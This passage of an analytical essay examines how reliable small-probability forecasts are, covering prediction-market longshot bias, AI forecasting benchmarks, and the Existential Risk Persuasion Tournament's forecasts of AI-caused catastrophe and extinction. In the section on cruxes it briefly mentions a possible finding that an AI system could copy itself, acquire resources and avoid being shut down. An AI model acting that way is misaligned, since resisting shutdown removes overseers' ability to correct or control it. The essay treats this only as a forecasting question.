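The two exchanges agree fairly well on political contracts two days to a week from closing, but much less well at some other times. More than a month ahead, a 5-cent price corresponds to a probability of 0.6% on Kalshi and 3.9% on Polymarket. At 6 to 12 hours before closing, it corresponds to about 1% on Kalshi and 6% on Polymarket, so the correction can raise a price. In the last hour of Kalshi's weather markets, the slope was 0.69, so a 5-cent price corresponds to about 12%. Le suggests that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast.

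These corrected figures are rough. Le's main analysis includes only prices from 5 to 95 cents, so a 5-cent contract is at the edge of the data. Like the correction for the Canadian analysts' forecasts, the figures come from one curve that covers the whole scale. The formula also ignores any general tendency for "yes" contracts to be overpriced.

*Makers and Takers* reports a weaker favorite-longshot bias in politics than in most other subjects, which appears to contradict Le, but the weaker result mostly reflects expensive contracts. At 5 cents, the fitted line for political contracts implies a win rate of 3.2%, slightly below the 3.4% for all subjects. The studies also weight the data differently. Bürgi and colleagues count each contract at most once a day during its last ten days. Le's slopes weight each trade by the number of contracts in it, so a few heavily traded elections have a large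 influence. When Le counts each trade equally, the political slopes on Kalshi fall by 0.33 on average.

Both studies indicate that a 5-cent political contract on Kalshi usually overstates the chance of the event. One suggests a true rate of about 3%, and the other suggests about 0.5% for contracts a few days from closing. A risk threshold of 1% falls between these estimates, so anyone applying it would need to know which is right.

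Le attributes the political bias to committed partisans on both sides, whose large bets cancel out and hold the price near 50%. On Kalshi, larger trades went with more compressed political prices, but on Polymarket the difference was small enough to be chance. Le could not see who was trading, so the explanation remains a guess. Assuming that technology markets resemble either political or sports markets would also be risky, because Le has no separate category for them, and technology launches on Polymarket fall under "Other", along with celebrity news and memes.

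### Metaculus and its AI questions

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast without betting money. Its "community prediction" is the median forecast, weighted toward recent forecasts. Because nobody has to buy the other side of a bet, fees and tied-up money can't distort the prediction, but a shared tendency among forecasters to overstate small chances still could.

Metaculus's record is good overall but weaker on AI. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reports a Brier score of 0.126 for all questions and 0.237 for those in the "artificial intelligence" category. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Metaculus objected that this category contained only a small subset of its AI questions. It reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and found a score of 0.207, or 0.182 for a version of the prediction that gives more weight to people with good records.

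A score of 0.207 is compatible with good calibration. Metaculus simulated what would happen if the community's probabilities on those 64 questions were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Many of the questions were hard to predict, so even well-calibrated forecasts could score this poorly, but for the same reason the score can't establish that calibration was good.

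Neither review separately counts how often events happened when the community put them below 10%. For AI, that count would have been very small, because even if the community had given 5% to all 64 questions, only about three of the events should have happened, and it gave many of them much higher probabilities. At least one low forecast outside AI was badly wrong. According to Grilo, the community's worst forecast just before a question was settled was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default, which it did.

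The record is also short. Grilo found only eight questions with a scorable forecast from five years before the outcome. These figures are from 2023, and the newer evidence from Metaculus comes mostly from tournaments in which people compete with AI systems. Some tournament questions are about AI, but Metaculus breaks down the results by question type, not by subject, so they don't update its record on AI.

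### AI forecasters and their average scores

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on average. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picked for their past accuracy, with the ten best bots in its tournament. The professionals' combined forecasts were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

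Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) explains what a point means. For each question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are those given to the outcome that happened. This is a version of the log score, so it exposes overconfidence about an unlikely event only if the event happens.

Suppose a tournament includes 20 independent questions about events with a 1% chance. The professionals correctly forecast 1%, and the bots forecast 0.1%. Each time an event doesn't happen, the bots gain 0.9 points on the professionals, and each time one does, they lose 230. There is an 82% chance that none of the 20 events happens, which would put the bots 18 points ahead on these questions even though every one of their forecasts was too low by a factor of ten. The spring comparison had 99 questions, of which only 63 were yes-or-no. Near-equal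 scores on a set this small are good evidence about ordinary forecasts but very weak evidence about forecasts of 1%.

Some bad tail forecasts are never scored. Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, partly to avoid enormous penalties. The same rule applies to people, but Metaculus acknowledges that bots aren't penalized for their very worst numeric forecasts. In the spring, the bots were 3.5 points ahead on numeric questions and 2.5 points behind on yes-or-no questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

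In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, although the institute had last polled the superforecasters in 2024. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see a market price. *The copier line*, a critique of these scores, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI system that copied the price would therefore score well, but it would also copy the market's favorite-longshot bias.

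### Fast growth and sudden reversals

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, directly studied the tails of AI forecasts. They tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them with an index that combines scores on many standard benchmarks. They asked each model for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast instead of a single probability. In a forecast of measles cases, for example, the 90th percentile would be the number of cases that, according to the model, had a 10% chance of being exceeded.

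Merrill and colleagues graded these ranges with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Each forecast implies a probability for every yes-or-no question of the form "Will the number be below z?", and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all possible values of z. The CRPS has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives a serious chance to absurdly high numbers gets a very bad score.

The first test used a computer strategy game in which AI players build empires. The researchers froze each game, described its state to the models and asked them to forecast later values, such as a player's treasury or territory. More capable models forecast better for the nearest dates, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy, but tended to do worse for the most distant dates, where the correlation was −0.42.

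Simulated epidemics helped to explain why. The models saw 60 steps of exponentially growing case numbers and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. They weren't told that the numbers were infections, or that a public health intervention would later bring cases down. The correlation was −0.62. When the researchers replaced the exponential growth with linear growth but kept a sudden fall, it became +0.61, so the fall alone didn't cause the problem. More capable models were better at spotting exponential growth and extended it further, which pushed their 90th percentiles far above the actual numbers after the fall. Their 10th percentiles changed much less.

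The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the 2000s crash and episodes of hyperinflation. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that growth had reversed. A forecaster who correctly gave continued growth a 20% chance would look wrong on a set of cases in which growth always stopped. Their measles data mostly avoid this problem because they include all 1,339 state-level seasons between 1928 and 1962 that had good enough records, whether or not the outbreak was severe. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The upper percentiles of these models' forecasts were useful in severe seasons but far too high in the more common mild ones.

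Knowing the subject didn't reliably help the models. When the prompt named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, more capable models were again more accurate. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crises in 46 of 48 direct questions. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

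A yes-or-no question can hide an error of this size. If prices rise over four years, a forecaster whose estimate was millions of times too high was still right that they would be higher. More capable models did better on the game's own yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treasury would exceed its earlier level, with a correlation of 0.45. Merrill and colleagues recommend that tests of AI forecasters either score the whole range of outcomes or ask about thresholds far out in the upper tail.

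That advice matters for capability thresholds, which often depend on whether fast growth in AI abilities will continue. A model that extends growth too readily would tend to overstate the chance of reaching a level far above the current trend, so a forecast of 10% might need to come down. But the size of that correction can't be calculated from the study, because the CRPS depends on the size of a model's misses as well as their frequency, and a few enormous misses can dominate the average. The CRPS also doesn't measure how often events happen when an AI system gives them a 1% or 5% chance. Measuring that would take the kind of count that Bürgi and colleagues made for cheap contracts, with thousands of separate events, and newer models might need their own count.

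## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

Few questions in the earlier tournaments and markets were about catastrophes, and most questions resolved within a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. From June to October they answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the rest of the century. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions tended to hold a particular view of long-term risk.

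*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) outlines the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, everyone forecast again.

Organizers can pay forecasters for accuracy when a question resolves in two years, but not when it resolves in 2100. For dates after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and the closest predictions scored best. The organizers also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. Reciprocal scoring gives participants a reason to study the other side's views, but it rewards them for correctly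 predicting what others believe even if everyone is making the same mistake.

### Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years. It counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Eighty-eight superforecasters and about 30 AI experts estimated the chance that AI will cause each outcome. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts.

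| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A 1% threshold for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 falls between the two groups' median forecasts. The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030, so the relative difference was largest where the probabilities were smallest. The groups disagreed less about other dangers, and least about nuclear war. The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

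Opinions also varied a lot within each group, which critics of these forecasts have emphasized. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. At least three of the 29 AI experts therefore thought extinction less likely than the median superforecaster did. The 16 superforecasters who were best at it had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, would exist by 2070. But about 26% of superforecasters put the chance at 50% or more, according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

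The same survey shows how rough the small numbers are. One question asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The median AI expert said 15%. Another asked for the chance of such a year by 2100, without mentioning AI, and the median AI expert said 5%. The second answer should be at least as high as the first, since it allows 30 more years and any cause of growth. The superforecasters' answers were inconsistent in the same way, but only slightly, at 3.8% and 3%.

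Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged this problem in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," he said, adding that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low. A separate survey of the public found that question format alone could change estimates of extinction risk enormously.

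The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. The effective altruism movement has long worried about AI catastrophe, and readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues. The 3% median is therefore better read as the view of 29 interested specialists than of AI researchers in general.

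### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no outcome in their lifetimes will embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long term.

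A forecaster can also make unremarkable short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones without being biased. They might expect ordinary progress until 2030 and disaster in 2060 because they think the disaster would require much more capable AI than will exist in 2030.

The format may also explain some of the stubbornness. Participants who commented on the announcement described anonymous teammates, hasty notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. One had forgotten their own reasoning by the time feedback arrived. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people less willing to change their minds.

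### What the first 38 questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. AI had advanced faster than the experts and superforecasters expected, and the superforecasters had underestimated its progress more. The table shows the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports from each group for four AI results. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

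| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The institute describes these figures as the probabilities that each group assigned to the outcomes achieved. For the three tests, this probably means the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached, because a forecast spread over a range of scores gives very little probability to any exact score. For the olympiad, it is the chance of a gold-medal score by 2025.

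Most participants probably never gave a probability like 2.3%, because the olympiad question asked for a year. On a similar question about the date of advanced AI, participants gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their forecasts. If the olympiad forecasts took the same form, 2025 fell before the earliest date that the typical superforecaster gave, and someone had to extrapolate from the stated dates to get 2.3%. The figure is good evidence that superforecasters thought a gold-medal score by 2025 was unlikely, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen 2.3% over 1% or 4%.

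Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

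These errors largely balanced out across all 38 questions. Among the groups of superforecasters and experts, the most and least accurate differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. On a question about an unlikely event, predicting no change amounts to a forecast of 0%, which gets a perfect score whenever the event doesn't happen. The no-change rule's success on 38 questions is therefore not a reason to treat the risk of AI catastrophe as zero. In 2022, the same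 rule would have given an AI gold medal at the olympiad a 0% chance.

The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. This is a reason to prefer group medians to one person's forecast for short-term questions, but it doesn't help in choosing between two groups' medians when the groups disagree about extinction.

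### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organizers had hoped that the accurate forecasters would share a view of long-term risk. If the people who did best on short-term questions had mostly given extinction a 0.1% chance, that would have been some reason to believe 0.1%.

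The study could easily have missed a modest relationship, in either direction, between skill and forecasts. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes any correlation toward zero. The participants were also a fairly skilled group, so their skill varied less and a relationship would have been harder to detect. Still, given this result, nobody can cite short-term accuracy in the tournament as support for a high or a low forecast.

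In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Hadshar mentions evidence that reciprocal scores track short-term accuracy, but nobody knows whether they track accuracy over decades. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another's views, and they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts thought. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may come from knowing one another.

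### How far the AI results should shift trust

The four AI results favor the experts, and a likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. Someone who starts with odds on the first forecaster over the second can multiply them by this ratio to get their new odds.

If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply:

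2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A person who began by trusting both groups equally would then be 98% confident in the experts' view of AI progress. But the results clearly weren't independent, because all four depended on language models improving quickly after the forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The experts' forecasts are also evidence against independence. If the results were independent, those forecasts would imply a probability of only 1 in 500 for all four successes, and the experts would look badly wrong too.

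The other extreme is to treat the four results as a single surprise. Then only one ratio, between about 2 and 4, should count, and the same person would be between two-thirds and four-fifths confident in the experts.

Both calculations probably overstate the experts' advantage, because they use the probability that each group gave to the actual score or anything higher. A proper likelihood ratio compares the probabilities given to the actual score alone. Even if AI progress had been disappointing, experts who expected high scores would have given a greater chance than the superforecasters to "at least this score", so a ratio of this kind would favor them whatever happened. The published summary doesn't include the full forecasts, but a rough adjustment is possible. If each group's forecasts formed bell curves of equal width, the four ratios would fall to between 1.4 and 2.9, and their product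 would fall from 65 to about 16.

The four results are partly correlated, so they count as more than one surprise but fewer than four. If the correlation among them were 0.5, the rough correction for related questions would leave 1.6 effective results. The combined ratio would then be about 5 using the published percentages, or 3 after the adjustment. Nobody knows the real correlation, but a factor of 3 to 5 seems a reasonable amount of credit to give the experts for their better forecasts of AI progress.

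Applying that factor directly to the extinction forecasts would be a mistake, because high scores on mathematics and reading tests are evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. For extinction to follow, the AI would also have to try to kill people or kill them by accident, people would have to give it enough power or fail to stop it, and it would have to be able to reach even remote populations. The tournament's teams argued about all of these conditions, and test scores provide very little evidence about any of them.

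The survey after the tournament gives an estimate of how much of the disagreement is about timing. Among those who answered it, the median superforecaster had given extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.225% chance. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, that median rose to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the test results had convinced superforecasters that AGI was certain by 2070, their median forecast would have been only half of the experts' forecast without that assumption. Under the assumption, the experts' median is still six times the superforecasters', and this remaining gap concerns what AGI would do once it existed.

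The choice of factor can still determine whether a risk appears to cross a threshold. Suppose someone initially gave the superforecasters' 0.38% ten times as much weight as the AI experts' 3%, for an average of about 0.6%. Multiplying the experts' weight by 3 would raise the average to just under 1%, and multiplying it by 65 would raise it to about 2.7%. A regulator with a 1% threshold could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same four results, depending on how independent it assumed they were.

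### Twenty-two people chosen for their disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive project, described in its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the institute recruited most of them through the effective altruism community or through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the institute selected participants for their opposing views, the two groups' medians show how far apart informed people can be, not what most experts think.

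The skeptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median forecast started at 25% and the skeptics' at 0.10%. Both groups then read, wrote and talked by video over eight weeks. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on this and the concerned group 31. By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen to 20% and the skeptics' had risen to 0.12%.

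Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

The project then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

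This is partly because the skeptics thought the evidence that would alarm them was unlikely to appear. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that they gave the finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. Multiplying 1% by 1% gives 0.01%, a tenth of their total forecast. The other nine-tenths came from futures in which no such warning appears by 2030, so a clean test result that year would give little reassurance to someone who shares their views.

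The groups agreed on some large questions. For example, both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the world. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

The two groups were also close on a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as evidence that the dispute is largely about timing. That seems partly right, but this question covered both a longer period and a broader set of harms, so either change could explain the agreement. A skeptic might think extinction very unlikely at any date and still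 expect AI to make many people miserable.

The two groups' forecasts rested on different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Each starting point implies a different reference class, and no question that resolves by 2030 can show which is right.

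Some forecasters who gave low probabilities were still concerned about the risk. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one skeptic wrote, and another thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Superforecasters in the original tournament also gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, although they thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

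### Newer forecasts and the questions due in 2030

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy about once a month. It also polls superforecasters and the public. A panel this large avoids one of the tournament's worst weaknesses, that only five to nine AI experts answered some of the main questions about when powerful AI would arrive.

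One LEAP question already has a partial answer. In a survey published in February 2026, panelists forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled humans by July 2026, which falls slightly short of beating the superforecasters. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity means only that the systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled humans. However, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that one system had already ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

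Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of 2022. Many of them thought the test made AI look more capable than it is, partly because it includes many questions about weather, sports and financial data. The result is not direct evidence about low probabilities, since a median date is a forecast with a 50% chance of being too late.

Other recent comparisons mostly match the tournament's results on AI progress. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most in the 18 months to October 2026, while AI experts underestimated it less. This makes the experts' advantage in 2022 less likely to be luck, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because anyone who expected rapid progress in 2022 and kept expecting it would have done better both times.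 Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters greatly underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but overestimated it on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified, where the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 81%.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. The median for experts of all kinds was 3%. The result will favor the AI experts by 9 to 1 if it happens, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if it doesn't.

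The forecasts of catastrophe will be even harder to compare. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that AI would not cause a catastrophe by 2030, and AI experts gave 99.65%. If none occurs by then, the result will favor the superforecasters by about 1.003 to 1. Doubling the odds in their favor would take about 200 independent results of that kind.

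## How wording and averaging change very small probabilities

Participants in the tournament gave their forecasts as percentages. A survey of the public run alongside it suggests that another format could have produced very different numbers, at least from people with little practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They came mostly from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who co-wrote a summary with the institute. They answered some of the tournament's questions, including the chance of human extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as a world population below 5,000. Their median forecasts were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

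The institute then asked the same respondents a new version of the question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Size of the fall |
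|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

### Two changes at once

The new version changed the format and also added examples, so the survey can't show whether one or both caused the fall. People generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may therefore be content to write 1%, but find "1 in 100" too alarming and choose a larger denominator. Percentages are also awkward for tiny numbers. Few people would think to type 0.0000067% for 1 in 15 million.

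Respondents may have learned from the examples how small a probability can be, but they may also have inferred that their answer belonged among the rare events on the list. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the newborn example. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that when the institute removed the rarest examples from a later version, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Those respondents seem to have used the number to mean "as unlikely as anything you have mentioned". This is evidence that the examples affected the answers, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from the format.

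Separating the effect of the odds format from the effect of the examples would take four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without the examples. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed a similar design, in which one group would see the same rare examples written as percentages and another would see odds with mostly everyday examples, such as rolling a five. It would also help to use new respondents, because people who have already answered 5% may take a list of rare events as a sign that the researchers thought their answer was too high.

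Surveys that ask for percentages don't agree with each other either. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier US survey in which the most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, compared with 2% in the institute's survey. Karger also describes a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance that it would cause human extinction at "maybe like 15%".

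An employee of the institute, replying to readers in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the institute had not tested it by September 2024, when Karger said in the interview that it might do so.

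The tournament offers some indirect evidence. Its superforecasters gave AI a median 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by 2030, so writing percentages didn't stop them from using very small numbers. The background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median for 2100 was not far from that, at 3%, but the superforecasters had the same list and their median was 0.38%. These results don't rule out a smaller effect, and a much smaller one would still matter, because a change of format that lowered the experts' median by a factor of only ten would take it from 3% to 0.3%.

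### Why small probabilities are unstable

People usually ignore very unlikely events, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking about the belief changes it. The post draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people make risky choices. If the effect is real, a survey can't recover what people thought about extinction before they were asked, since most of them weren't thinking about it.

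Experiments on estimation give a rough shape to the overstatement. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites work by Zhang and Maloney, who found that people distort probabilities they have seen or remembered in a regular way on the scale of log-odds. (The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that.) In a simple version of the pattern,

stated odds = (true odds)ᵞ

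where γ is less than 1. This is the same kind of curve that Le used to correct market prices. If γ were 0.5, a person would turn 40% into 45%, 1% into 9%, and one in a million into 0.1%. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and the pattern comes mostly from events common enough for people to have observed, so nobody should use it to correct a forecast of extinction.

Random error also pushes small estimates upward. Suppose everyone in a group believes an event has a 1% chance of happening, but they answer a little carelessly. Their answers can reach 10% or 20% but can't go below zero, so the group's average rises. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an end-of-scale effect, and adds that people tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, a tendency that can carry over into the group's combined forecast.

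Small probabilities can come out too low when a question asks for probabilities across a whole range of outcomes. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) had people bid in an auction against a random opponent and then state their beliefs about the opponent's bids. The stated beliefs were more concentrated than the distribution the researchers had described to them. A forecaster asked for a probability distribution over the world's population in 2100 might therefore assign almost no probability to a population near zero, yet answer 5% when asked directly about extinction.

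Some people write 50% when they mean that they don't know. A survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives suggestive evidence of this. The median AI researcher gave a 25% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. When each group guessed the other's median, the typical guess was 50%. Some respondents may really have expected 50%, but when the survey instead asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the typical guesses were only 10 to 15 years too early. A few such 50% answers can greatly raise a small average. If nine people say 0.1% and a tenth says 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 5.1%.

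Listing the ways an event could happen tends to raise the total probability people give it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in the 1990s that people's separate estimates for deaths from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than their estimate for natural causes as a whole. The same could easily happen with extinction. A person who gives 1% to extinction from any cause might give 0.5% each to AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, asteroids and volcanoes, because 0.5% feels small, for a total of about 2.5%.

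### Odds and familiar risks

Odds avoid the string of zeros in very small probabilities. For probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* favors expected frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, over percentages. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because readers may take the larger X for the larger risk. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* reports that 20% of German and US participants couldn't identify the biggest risk among 1%, 5% and 10%, and almost 30% couldn't do so among 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Someone who makes this mistake when asked to fill in the X in "1 in X" could write a huge number to express great alarm. The institute's second survey used this format, though college graduates probably make the mistake less often.

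Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, suggested a gentler version in which respondents first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics would learn that they attribute 80% of the risk to natural pandemics, and could then change either number. Checks like this would have caught some inconsistent answers in the tournament. One participant remembered a teammate who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050.

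The institute has discussed comparison with familiar risks more than any other remedy. Karger demonstrated it on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer was about 1 in 50,000. Karger himself says that one success proves little. The comparison also gave Rodriguez information, since lightning strikes and stings are both rare accidents with recorded deaths. The death rate from lightning is not evidence about AI, so in a question about extinction the comparison can only help people express a belief they already have.

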